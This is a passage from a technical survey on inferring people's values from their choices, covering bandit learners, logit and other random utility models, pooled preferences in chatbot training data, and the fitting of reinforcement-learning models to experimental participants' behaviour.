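The upper-credible-limit learner, which researchers have used to model people, is similar to UCB but adds some randomness. The Gittins index is the best strategy for a learner that discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

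With natural logarithms, 0.49 means the observer's beliefs gave the true rates a density about 1.6 times as high as before, and −0.23 means about 0.8 times as high. For three of the five learners, ignoring learning made the observer's beliefs less accurate than before, because a learner's first few choices are largely guesses and the observer took them for the choices of someone who already knew the arms.

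Even the correct model helped little with Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit, because their early choices are so random that five choices reveal almost nothing. Chan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any learning rule. If four arms are equally likely to be best, a robot can identify the best one with an error rate of at most 10% only if the learner's choices carry at least 0.8 of the possible 2 bits of information about which arm it is.

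The second experiment used a robot that pulls arms on the learner's behalf. Chan and colleagues trained a separate robot for each type of learner and then paired every robot with every learner. The table shows how much reward the robot added over 50 rounds, compared with the learner acting alone. The rows are the actual learners, and the columns are the learners each robot was trained for.

| Actual | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Informed |
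|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

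Excluding the informed chooser, 20 pairings matched a robot with a kind of learner it was not trained for. In 16 of these, the robot did better than one that did not account for learning, but in 11 of the 20 it left the learner worse off than with no help. An epsilon-greedy learner benefited only from the robot trained for it.

A robot trained for the wrong learning rule can still help. The robot trained for epsilon-greedy learners helped all the others except the Gittins learner, which already plays so well that even the robot trained for it reduced its reward slightly. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training.

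The second table measures how much the robot helped the learner, not how accurately it inferred the learner's values. The robot's pulls also changed what the learner saw, so a poor result could come from bad exploration as well as from a wrong inference. The researchers list their use of simple simulated strategies instead of real people's as a significant limitation.

### Discarding the early choices

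Nisan and Noti dropped the first half of each game so they would not have to explain how people learn. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) propose "suffix imitation", a similar approach for contextual bandits. The observer discards the early choices and fits a decision rule to the rest.

With three fixed arms, this would discard nearly all the informative choices, because a learner that has finished learning only pulls A. In a contextual bandit, a learner that knows exactly what it wants still faces new comparisons. Suppose a viewer has learned that she cares twice as much about humour as about suspense. She will choose a film with one extra point of humour over a film with 1.9 extra points of suspense, but not over one with 2.1. These two choices place the ratio of her humour weight to her suspense weight between 1.9 and 2.1.

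If she always picks the film with the highest score, her late choices can reveal only this ratio, because the scale and level of the scores do not affect which film ranks first. The ratio is enough to predict which film she will choose, but not to determine how much more she enjoys it than the others.

Fitting the late choices recovers the true ratio only under certain conditions:

- The learner's estimates must be close to the truth by the time the suffix begins.
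- What it values must stay the same from then on.
- The options must differ in enough ways, since an observer who never sees humour traded off against suspense cannot compare their weights.

This approach does not require the observer to know how the learner updates its estimates, unlike the method of Xu and colleagues and the first method of Hüyük and colleagues, which use the whole record.

The observer also has to decide how many early rounds to discard. Suppose the chance of a mistaken choice in round t is 1/√t and the record has 10,000 rounds. About 2% of the choices are then mistaken. Dropping the first 5,000 rounds lowers the share of mistakes among the remaining choices to about 1.2% but makes the sampling error about 1.4 times as large. Dropping the first 9,000 lowers the share only to 1.0%, while the sampling error more than triples. Dropping the first half therefore achieves most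 of the possible reduction in mistakes, at least when they become rarer at this rate.

Discarding early choices, however many, won't help if the learner has settled on the wrong arm. The late choices of the unlucky greedy learner that got stuck on C look the same as those of a learner that has correctly found C to be the best arm.

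## Utility differences from steady choice frequencies

An informed chooser has nothing left to learn, so the observer no longer needs to model how the chooser's beliefs change. Suppose a person knows arms A, B and C well and picks among them on many similar occasions. If she always takes the option she values most, she takes A every time, and B whenever A is unavailable. Those choices reveal the full ranking, but repeating them adds nothing. Values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 lead to the same choices as 0.8, 0.79 and 0.01.

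Noise makes her choices more informative. If she sometimes takes B over A but almost never takes C over A, B is probably closer to A than C is. To turn this into a number, economists and psychologists often use a random utility model. On each occasion, every option's utility gets a random addition, such as a passing mood or a slip, and the person takes the option with the highest total. With two options,

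P(A over B) = F( (utility of A − utility of B) / noise scale )

where F is an increasing curve that depends on the noise law. A single frequency implies no particular difference unless the observer assumes something about F. If A wins 73% of the time, any positive difference fits, because some increasing curve reaches 73% at that point.

### The logit model

The most common choice of F comes from three separate lines of work. Bradley and Terry used it for paired comparisons in 1952. In 1959 Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive weight. The ratio between the frequencies of two options then stays the same whatever else is on offer. If we write each weight as exp(utility / s), where s is the noise scale, Luce's rule gives

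log( P(A) / P(B) ) = (utility of A − utility of B) / s

The left-hand side is the log odds of A against B. In the 1970s McFadden connected this formula to random utility. Take s = 1 and suppose that each noise term is independent and falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), which is known as the Gumbel distribution. The derivation has three steps:

1. The probability that every option's total is below t is exp(−W e^(−t)), where W is the sum of e^utility over all options.
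2. The density of the highest total at t is therefore W e^(−t) exp(−W e^(−t)). The part of it that comes from A being the highest is e^(utility of A) × e^(−t) exp(−W e^(−t)).
3. A's part is the same fraction of the whole at every t, so A wins with probability e^(utility of A) / W. This is Luce's rule.

If the informed chooser takes A 60 times out of 100, B 30 times and C 10 times, the log odds are log 2 = 0.69 for A against B and log 6 = 1.79 for A against C. With a noise scale of 0.28, B's utility is 0.19 below A's and C's is 0.50 below A's, close to the gaps in the three-arm example. With a scale of 0.56, the gaps are 0.39 and 1.00. As with an unknown UCB bonus, more data cannot determine the scale, because doubling all the utilities and the noise scale leaves every frequency unchanged. Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the frequencies unchanged.

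So logit frequencies identify utilities up to a shift if the observer knows the noise scale. Otherwise, they identify utilities only up to a shift and a scale, which still determines the ratios of utility gaps. In this example, C is 2.6 times as far below A as B is. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, prove a similar result for shops that label some of their products, for instance as bestsellers. In their version of Luce's model, the observer can determine the weights only up to a common factor. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, infer the hidden payoffs of a game from the players' moves and prove that payoff differences are identifiable under a logit response. Their algorithm takes the noise parameter as an input, which sets the unit of the payoffs.

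The noise scale can differ greatly between people. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalyses 31,854 choices by 25 participants who had to pick which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the angles, so the true gaps are known. A gap of one step raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for one participant and by 2.70 for another, which corresponds to 61% and 94% correct choices. An observer who assumed both had the same noise scale would conclude that the gap was six times as large for the second person. Models of learning have the same problem, because they include the inverse of the noise scale as a sensitivity parameter.

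Sampling error falls faster for an informed chooser than it did for learners. With 100 choices, the standard error of the log odds is 0.22 for A against B and 0.34 for A against C. Increasing the number of choices to 400 halves both errors, because the chooser keeps taking B and C at a steady rate. A UCB learner needed billions of extra rounds for the same improvement.

### How much depends on the noise law

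If the noise terms are normal instead of Gumbel, the curve F is the normal distribution function and the model is called probit. The table compares logit and probit with two other models. The second column shows how much larger the utility difference must be to produce a choice frequency of 99% than to produce one of 73%. The third gives the predicted frequency of choosing A over C when A is chosen over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time.

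| Noise in each option | Difference at 99% divided by difference at 73% | Predicted frequency of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.2 | 89.0% |
| Normal (probit) | 3.8 | 89.0% |
| Gumbel (logit) | 4.6 | 88.0% |
| Cauchy (frequent extreme values) | 36 | 83.6% |

The ratio of the two utility differences is 2.33 / 0.61 under the probit model and 4.60 / 0.99 under the logit model. These ratios differ by about a fifth, although both models fit the two frequencies perfectly.

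Uniform and normal noise can in principle be told apart by how often A is chosen over C, but their predictions for that frequency differ by only one percentage point. Even if the observer knew the two 73% figures exactly, it would take about 4,000 choices between A and C for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the observer has to estimate all three frequencies from equally many choices, it takes about 8,500 per pair. This makes it practically impossible to distinguish the two kinds of noise in this way, even though they imply different ratios.

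Logit and probit disagree much less for moderate frequencies. Comparing 80% with 60% gives a ratio of 3.4 under logit and 3.3 under probit. The assumed law matters most near 0% and 100%, the same frequencies that were hardest to invert for Thompson sampling. An observer who can choose which options to compare should therefore avoid pairs in which one option is almost always chosen, and link very different options through intermediate ones.

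Some conclusions about magnitudes hold under all four laws. If A is chosen over B as often as B is chosen over C, B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. If A is chosen over B more often than B is chosen over C, the utility difference between A and B is larger than that between B and C. These conclusions assume only that the same curve applies to every pair. With many closely spaced options, an observer could estimate the curve from the choices instead of assuming it, though this would take a great many choices.

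### Ranking options without a noise law

An observer who only wants to rank the options can assume much less. Manski proved in 1975 that choice frequencies rank options by utility if the noise terms are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, restates this result and notes that later authors weakened the condition to exchangeability. Noise is exchangeable if swapping the noise terms of any options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Exchangeable terms can be correlated. For example, a good mood may raise all of them together.

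Suppose A has a higher utility than B, but B wins on some occasion. If their noise terms had been swapped, A would have won. Because the noise terms are exchangeable, the original and swapped outcomes are equally likely, so A must win at least as often as B. If A, B and C are chosen 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, we can therefore rank A above B and B above C without choosing between logit and probit models.

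Komarova also shows that choice frequencies can rank the options correctly even if the chooser does not always maximise utility, as long as her mistakes favour no particular option. For example, she could take the option with the highest total only 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time.

The ranking can be wrong if the chooser does not always consider every option. With two options, this is easy to correct. Suppose she considers only A 10% of the time, only B 30% of the time and both 60% of the time. If the two were equally good, she would choose A 40% of the time. If she chooses A 45% of the time, A is therefore better, even though she chooses B more often. The observer needs to know only the difference between how often she considers A alone and how often she considers B alone.

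With three options, a correction of this kind works only if attention is balanced. If the chooser sometimes considers all three, ranking A against B this way requires the chooser to consider the pairs {A, C} and {B, C} equally often. Komarova proves that without this balance, no linear rule based on the frequencies can distinguish the two rankings for every exchangeable noise law, if utilities vary enough. The conditions become more demanding with more options.

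One of her examples has a chooser who considers all three options 80% of the time, only A and C 18% of the time, only B and C 1.5%, and only A and B 0.5%. If all three were equally good, the chooser would take A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%. Suppose the observed frequencies are instead 16% for A, 12.8% for B and 71.2% for C. These fit one exchangeable noise law under which A is better than B, and another under which B is better than A. So even an observer who knows exactly how attention works cannot rank A and B without knowing more about the noise.

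Noise that is not exchangeable causes a similar problem even for someone who considers every option. In another of Komarova's cases, the noise terms are normal with equal variances, but those of B and C have a correlation of 0.7, while A's has correlations of −0.3 with B's and −0.1 with C's. If the three options were equally good, she would choose A 42% of the time, B 32% and C 26%. A is chosen most often because B and C tend to have high noise terms at the same time, so each often keeps the other from being chosen. Even if A were slightly worse than B, she would still choose it more often. But if she compared only two equally good options, she would choose each half the time, since the difference between their noise terms is symmetric around zero. Pairwise choices can therefore be safer for ranking than choices among all the options.

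The observer can again recover the ranking if they know the attention probabilities and the noise distribution up to a common shift and scale. Komarova proves that each set of frequencies then fits only one set of utility differences relative to the noise scale, under conditions that rule out, for example, options the chooser never compares with the rest. The observer therefore recovers magnitudes as well as ranks, but must know about as much about the noise as the logit model assumes.

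### When noise differs from pair to pair

The analysis so far uses the same noise scale for every comparison, but some differences are easier to notice than others. A person comparing two reports can see at a glance which is longer, but may need an hour to find an error in one of them. If her choices split nearly 50–50, the reports may be equally good, or she may have missed the error.

Xing models this by letting the log odds for each pair be

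log odds = default + attention × utility difference

where attention is zero or more and plays the role of one over the noise scale. The default is a push towards one option that has nothing to do with its value, such as its place on the screen. Xing proves that if both can vary freely between pairs, any utilities at all fit any set of choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1. One sets the defaults to whatever is left over after subtracting attention times the utility difference. Without defaults, the majority in each pair does show which option is better, but any utilities in the right order fit.

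Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time. The log odds are about 1, 1 and 2. All three rows of this table fit these log odds equally well.

| Utilities of A, B, C | Attention for A–B, B–C, A–C | Defaults for A–B, B–C, A–C |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 1/9, 1, 1/5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 4 |

The first row is the ordinary logit reading. In the second, the chooser greatly prefers A but has trouble noticing its advantages. In the third, C is the best option, and the choices favor other options only because of the defaults. Collecting more choices of the same kind or fitting a more flexible model would not show which row is correct, because the observed data depend only on the sum in the formula.

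Ranking options also takes more choices when attention is low. By Xing's lower bound, deciding which of two options is better with an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 3.24 / (attention × difference)² choices. If attention × difference is 0.1, the minimum is 324 choices, and halving attention raises it to about 1,300.

Uneven attention can lead a logit fit to the wrong ranking even when the better option in every pair is chosen more often. In Xing's example, A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. With the attention levels he chooses, A beats each of the others about 60% of the time, and B beats C about 88% of the time. No three utilities can produce these frequencies under logit, so the fit can only approximate them. It ranks B above A because B wins about 64% of the time on average (40% against A and 88% against C), while A wins about 60%.

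The observer can detect this kind of inconsistency because, under logit, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. In the example, 0.4 + 2.0 is far from 0.4. More generally, Xing proves that a single set of utilities can fit all the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every chain of options that returns to its starting point. But all three rows of the table above pass this test, so passing it does not show that attention was equal or that there were no defaults.

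Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and pick the better one. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no single set of scores can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average, and would give 4.2% or more in fewer than 1% of cases.

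This is fairly good evidence against an exact logit model for these votes, but the misfit is small. The strength of the evidence also depends on how ties are treated, since counting each tie as half a win for each side raises the p-value from 0.008 to 0.06. Xing points out that the result does not show that attention is the cause, because the votes come from many people and many different questions.

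### Pooling people who disagree

The same three frequencies can arise in a population where nobody makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C, 28% rank them B, C, A, and 12% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. All the variation in the pooled data comes from differences between people, but the logit model treats it as noise around one shared set of utilities.

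For example, if there are only two options, and 60% of people prefer x to y by 1 while 40% prefer y to x by 5, x gets 60% of choices. But y has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. If the intensities were swapped, x would still get 60% of choices but would have the higher average utility, by 2.6. The logit model would give x the same advantage in both cases, 0.41 times the noise scale.

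Some noise within each person's choices would restore part of the missing information. If everyone chose by the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, the first group would take x only 73% of the time, while the second would almost always take y. Overall, 44% of choices would be x. The pooled log odds would be 0.24 in favour of y, much less than the true difference of 1.4. Each choice counts once, however strong the preference behind it, so the data hardly distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 50.

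The average assumes that utilities can be compared between people, but choices do not provide a common unit. If one person's utilities and noise scale both become five times as large, her choices stay the same but the average changes. To call y better on average, the observer needs some basis for putting the two groups on one scale.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of fitting a single set of utilities to choices that depend on something unrecorded, such as who made them. Chatbot developers do this when they pool many people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students with low incomes. A model trained on the pooled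 choices learns to leave the grants out, which slightly benefits the majority but does much more harm to the students who need the money.

Their main theorem says that the logit fit ranks options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the others, when every pair comes up equally often. The proof compares the wins that the fitted model predicts with the wins in the data. For each option *i*, the best fit satisfies

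Σ P(*i* over *j*) = Σ F(utility of *i* − utility of *j*)

where both sums run over the other options and F is the logit curve. The right-hand side is larger for options with higher fitted utilities, so the option with more wins must have the higher utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large utilities, to make sure that a best fit always exists, and the ranking stays the same.

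This explains why B came first in the example, with a Borda count of 64% against 60% for A and 26% for C. It also means that the ranking of A and B depends on whether C is in the data. Without C, only the direct comparison between A and B remains, and A wins it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the logit fit can disagree with average utility even when every majority agrees with it. To see this in the example, suppose the first group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two groups give 2 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. The averages are 6 for A, 1.28 for B and 0.52 for C. In each pair, the majority prefers the option with the higher average, but the logit fit still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, however many there are.

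Borda count partly reflects how strongly people feel, because it depends on how many other options each person ranks between two given ones. Suppose there are eleven options, and each person's utilities for them are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 in some order. If 60% of people put x one place above y and 40% put y five places above x, then y's average win rate is 14 percentage points higher than x's. The fit therefore ranks y above x, in line with average utility, even though x wins 60% of their direct comparisons. The fit can be far off when places in the ranking don't match utility as they do in this example.

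Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so every option's average utility equaled its number. The fitted utilities instead closely followed Borda count, which ranks the options at 0.9 and 0.4 equally.

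People who know how the fit works may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three groups, the 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's Borda count would fall from 64% to 34%, and A would come first with 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a mean and a variance for each option, instead of a single utility, to detect unrecorded differences. They tested this on chatbot answers that people had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The option explained 89% of the variation in fitted utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers pooled the two without recording which criterion applied. A drop like this suggests that the data combine judgments made by different standards, but it does not show how much each person cares.

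An observer can also test whether a population of consistent utility maximisers could have produced the data. Cheung and Masatlioglu describe a product that has a 70% share when no product carries a label, 45% when only one of its two rivals carries one, and 10% when both do. No such population fits these shares, even if some buyers respond to labels. In their model, a label only makes a product more attractive, so anyone who leaves when both rivals have labels would also leave when at least one of them alone has a label. Each label alone lowers the product's share by 25 points, so both together can lower it by at most 50, to 20%.

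### When the logit reading is justified

These failures involve differences in noise between comparisons or differences between people, and an observer can often limit both by design. The best case is one person who chooses many times between the same options under the same conditions, since this avoids mixing people. Her choices should also be independent. If she repeats her last answer to seem consistent, a hundred choices may contain little more information than ten.

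If her attention is equally poor for every pair, it divides all the log odds by the same amount and leaves the ratios of gaps unchanged. The observer can make equal attention more plausible by presenting all options in the same format and giving her enough time for the harder comparisons.

When choices favour a default position, it helps to swap the options' positions and analyse each position separately. Suppose A's advantage over B is 1 in log odds, and being on the left adds 1 to an option's log odds. A then wins 88% of the time on the left and 50% of the time on the right. Pooling the choices gives 69%, or log odds of only 0.80. Averaging the log odds from the two positions, 2 and 0, gives the correct value of 1. Swapping positions doesn't correct for a default that always favours the same option, such as a familiar brand.

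Pooled data can also be good enough for some purposes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except in some unusual cases, the logit fit recovers the correct order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each. That assumption would be reasonable for minor differences in taste, but not for the Pell Grant example, where one option matters enormously to a minority. On Chatbot Arena, a single score per model predicts votes almost as well as a separate frequency for each pair. The best logit fit loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote.

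The observer should then test the restrictions that the model places on the data:

- The log odds should add up along every chain of options. With 100 choices per pair, the sum around the cycle in the 60%, 60% and 88% example would be nearly five standard errors from zero.
- The ratio between two frequencies should not change when a third option is added or removed. If the chooser takes A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, she should take A two thirds of the time when C is gone. A near-copy of B is a particularly demanding test, because it will probably take more choices from B than from A.
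- The frequencies should be stable over time. If the early and late choices differ, the person may still be learning, or her tastes may have changed.
- The fitted utilities should predict choices between pairs that the observer left out of the fit.

If the data pass, ratios of gaps between moderately different options are fairly reliable, because logit and probit models give nearly the same values for them. The gaps are still measured in units of the chooser's own noise. To express them in money or rewards, the observer needs other data, such as choices involving known prices, or ratings and response times.

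## Fitting learning models to people's choices in bandit experiments

Psychologists and neuroscientists who run bandit experiments set and record the rewards, but they cannot see how much a reward matters to the person who receives it. Ten points may excite one participant and leave another indifferent. Researchers often want to measure this difference, for instance to find out whether people with depression value rewards less than others do.

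### Value updates and softmax choice

In the standard model, a person keeps a value for each arm and adjusts it after every pull of that arm:

new value = old value + α × (ρ × reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error goes into the new value. The sensitivity ρ converts the experimenter's points or cents into the person's own units. Many papers leave it out, which amounts to assuming it equals 1.

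Suppose each arm in the three-arm example gives a reward of 0 or 1, the learning rate is 0.1, the sensitivity is 1 and every value starts at 0. If the first pull of A gives 1, A's value rises to 0.1. If the next pull of A gives 0, the value falls to 0.09. After many pulls, it keeps fluctuating around A's mean reward of 0.8, because each new reward moves it by a tenth of the prediction error.

A softmax rule then turns the values into choice probabilities:

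P(arm *i*) = exp(β × value of *i*) / Σ exp(β × value of *j*)

This is the logit formula again, with the inverse temperature β in place of one over the noise scale. If the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, β = 3 gives probabilities of 56%, 31% and 13%, while β = 10 gives 88%, 12% and less than 1%. To fit the model, the experimenter looks for the parameters that make the person's choices most probable, given the rewards the person saw.

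### Sensitivity and inverse temperature

Let U be the value that an arm would have after the same rewards if the sensitivity were 1. If the starting values are scaled by ρ as well, the actual value V equals ρU at the start. If V equals ρU in one round, then after the next reward

new V = (1 − α) × ρU + α × ρ × reward = ρ × new U

so the equality holds in every round. The softmax rule uses β × V, which equals βρ × U. The choices therefore depend only on the product of sensitivity and inverse temperature. The table shows this for a person who has just received a reward of 1 from A, with a learning rate of 0.1, and now chooses between A and an untried arm.

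| Sensitivity | Inverse temperature | Value of A | Inverse temperature × value | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65% |

Suppose a group of patients has a product of 3 and a comparison group has a product of 6. The patients may care half as much about the rewards, or they may care just as much but choose more erratically.

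Nunes and Rudiuk (2018), in *The Importance of Constraint Smoothness for Parameter Estimation in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, describe an influential claim about depression. In a task where most people develop a bias towards the more rewarding answer, people with major depression tend not to. A 2013 analysis by Huys and colleagues attributed this to insensitivity to reward rather than impaired learning. In the standard model, choices can help separate these explanations because the learning rate affects how quickly behaviour changes, but they cannot separate insensitivity to reward from noisier choice.

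Comparisons within a person are easier. If someone has a sensitivity of 2 to wins and 1 to losses, and one inverse temperature applies throughout, changing it rescales both sensitivities and leaves their ratio at 2.

A fixed starting value other than zero can appear to solve the problem, but only because the experimenter has assumed a value in the person's own units that nobody observed. Suppose the experimenter assumes that both arms start at exactly 0.5 whatever the sensitivity, and the first pull of A pays nothing. A's value falls to 0.45, and the two cases now differ, since the probability of choosing A again is 46.3% with an inverse temperature of 3 and 47.5% with 2.

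Starting values can also affect how well a model fits. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* sets them at 0.5 for pairs of options that can win a point and at −0.5 for pairs that can lose one. Where participants faced both kinds of pair, these values fitted their choices better than starting at zero. The main result, a difference in reward learning rates between contexts, stayed significant whether the researchers used these values, started at zero or estimated the starting value from the data.

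### How studies fix the unit

The simplest solution is to include only one of the two parameters. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) puts a sensitivity in the value update, starts all values at zero and uses a softmax rule with no inverse temperature. Its "sensitivity" is therefore the product of sensitivity and inverse temperature. This is fine for predicting choices, but a reader could easily mistake that product for a measure of only how much someone cares about rewards.

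In *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2018) kept both parameters but fixed the value of one. They analysed the choices of 68 American combat veterans, 39 of whom had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the loss part of the task, participants chose between two symbols. One led to a small loss of 20 to 30 cents 75% of the time and otherwise to a large loss of 70 to 80 cents, and the other had the opposite odds.

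The researchers first estimated each person's inverse temperature in a model without sensitivity. They then fixed the inverse temperature at the group mean and estimated sensitivity. Because the second model used the same inverse temperature for everyone, if one veteran chose more erratically than another, some of that difference could appear as a lower sensitivity estimate.

Their sensitivity parameter multiplied only the large loss, so the small loss could in principle have served as a unit, but in practice this would help little. With losses of 25 and 75 cents, the model predicts that a person who has learned the odds picks the better symbol about 73% of the time if the sensitivity is 1 and the inverse temperature is 4, and also if the sensitivity is 2 and the inverse temperature is 1.6. Only finer details of the model, such as the starting values and the rate at which an unchosen symbol's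 value decays, could distinguish these two cases.

The study's main question was about attention. In its preferred model, surprising outcomes increase the "associability" of a symbol, and the person then learns more from the next outcome of that symbol:

new associability = (1 − η) × old associability + η × |prediction error|

The associability multiplies the learning rate, and η is a weight that differs between people. This model fitted better than one without associability for 81% of participants when they were learning from losses, but for none when learning from gains. The average η was clearly higher in veterans with PTSD than in veterans without it. It was also higher than in a separate group of 20 people who had depression but not PTSD. The ordinary learning rate was similar in veterans with and without PTSD.

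Fixing the inverse temperature may have affected this result too. In the standard model, fixing β rather than ρ does not affect the learning rate. Here, however, the size of prediction errors affects the learning rate, and sensitivity changes that size. Suppose η is 0.3, associability starts at 1 and the first outcome is a loss of 75 cents on a symbol with a value of zero. Associability falls to 0.93 if the sensitivity is 1 but rises to 1.15 if it is 2. If fixing the inverse temperature makes a person's sensitivity estimate wrong, their estimate of η could therefore be wrong as well. The difference between the groups may still be real, but refitting the model with the inverse temperature fixed at other values would be a useful check.

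Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, fitted two families of models, one with an inverse temperature and one with a sensitivity. Their final sample of 150 people did the same online task twice, about 12 days apart. In each of 150 rounds, participants chose between two symbols. One symbol won a point 75% of the time and lost a point otherwise, while the other had the opposite odds. The symbols swapped roles nine times.

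The best model overall was a sensitivity model with one learning rate and separate sensitivities for wins and losses. It also updated the unchosen symbol's value as if that symbol had given the opposite outcome. Its parameters had good to excellent reliability between sessions when the researchers used the whole group's results to stabilize each person's estimates. The reliability of the best inverse-temperature model's parameters ranged from poor to good.

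These results don't show that people differ more in sensitivity than in choice noise. With starting values at zero, the simplest models in the two families make identical predictions. The winning models also differed in other ways, since the best inverse-temperature model had two learning rates and a discount for the unchosen symbol. High reliability shows that the product of a person's sensitivity and inverse temperature is stable, whether the fitted parameter is called sensitivity or inverse temperature.

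Participants' average estimated sensitivity to wins rose from 2.05 in the first session to 2.51 in the second. They had practised, which could have made their choices less noisy, and the second session offered a larger bonus, which could have made them care more. Less noise alone would have raised their sensitivity to losses by the same 22%, but that sensitivity barely changed, from −0.70 to −0.71. If the model is right, wins came to count for more relative to losses.

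Researchers often correlate such parameters with brain activity or performance in another task. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020) show in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* that these correlations can depend on which parameter one fixes. They simulated 20 people detecting a faint signal. In their model, a person reports a signal when a noisy impression exceeds a criterion. An outside factor influenced only the criterion, but the noise also varied between people.

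| Fixed for everyone | Apparent effect of the outside factor |
|---|---|
| Noise | Strongly related to the criterion |
| Signal strength | Most strongly related to the noise, less so to the criterion |
| Criterion | Weakly and negatively related to signal strength |

Van Maanen and Miletić found the same problem in real data on how well people judge short intervals of time. In their original analysis, people with poor timing seemed to need less evidence before making a choice. When they instead fixed the amount of evidence needed, people with poor timing seemed to gather evidence for the wrong answer faster. Both versions fit the data equally well, and they agree when each parameter is read as a ratio to the fixed parameter. Van Maanen and Miletić therefore recommend stating the units.

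They apply the same reasoning to bandit experiments, but write that choices depend on the ratio of inverse temperature to sensitivity. This appears to be a slip, since choices depend on the product. An inverse temperature of 3 with a sensitivity of 2 produces the same choices as an inverse temperature of 2 with a sensitivity of 3. The product is 6 in both cases, but the ratios are 1.5 and 0.67.

van Maanen and Miletić also suggest fixing only the group average and letting individuals vary around it. This is more realistic, but assumptions about the group then determine how to divide each person's product. Suppose the average product is 6 and someone has a product of 12. If sensitivity and inverse temperature vary independently and equally in proportional terms, the best guess is that both are 1.41 times the average. If only sensitivity varies, it must be twice the average. The person's choices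 fit both answers equally well.

Brain recordings might help, because sensitivity changes the size of prediction errors and inverse temperature does not. *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach* confirms in simulations that differences in inverse temperature do not create spurious differences in how strongly the brain encodes prediction errors. A group with twice the sensitivity should therefore show a stronger signal. To infer higher sensitivity from a stronger signal, however, one must assume that a prediction error of a given size produces the same signal in both groups.

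### Parameter recovery

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, researchers can test their method with parameter recovery. They simulate people with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimates with the true values. If they simulate someone with a sensitivity of 2 and an inverse temperature of 3 and try to estimate both, the fit may return 3 and 2, or 1 and 6, so the individual estimates will be useless even when their product is accurate.

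Recovery can also reveal parameters that are separable in theory but hard to tell apart in a short experiment. Suppose one person has a learning rate of 0.1 and a product of 6, and another has a learning rate of 0.2 and a product of 3. After one reward of 1 from an arm, both choose it over an untried arm 65% of the time. After two such rewards, the probabilities are 76% and 75%, and after ten in a row they are 98% and 94%. If participants stop after a few rounds, it is therefore hard to distinguish a fast learner with noisy choices from a slow learner with consistent ones.

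The range of simulated people matters for the same reason. Someone whose product is close to zero chooses almost at random, so no method can recover their learning rate. *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models* tests a four-parameter model on every combination of three plausible values per parameter, which gives 81 datasets of 40 simulated people each.

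Nunes and Rudiuk simulated 30 people in each of 288 conditions to study the limits that researchers place on parameters. The conditions varied in the numbers of rounds, arms and contexts, the noise in the rewards, and how fast the reward probabilities changed. Hard limits often pushed estimates onto the boundary, so two people with different learning rates could get the same estimate. This matters for any comparison that relies on the order of people or groups. Nunes and Rudiuk recommend a penalty that makes extreme values gradually less likely.

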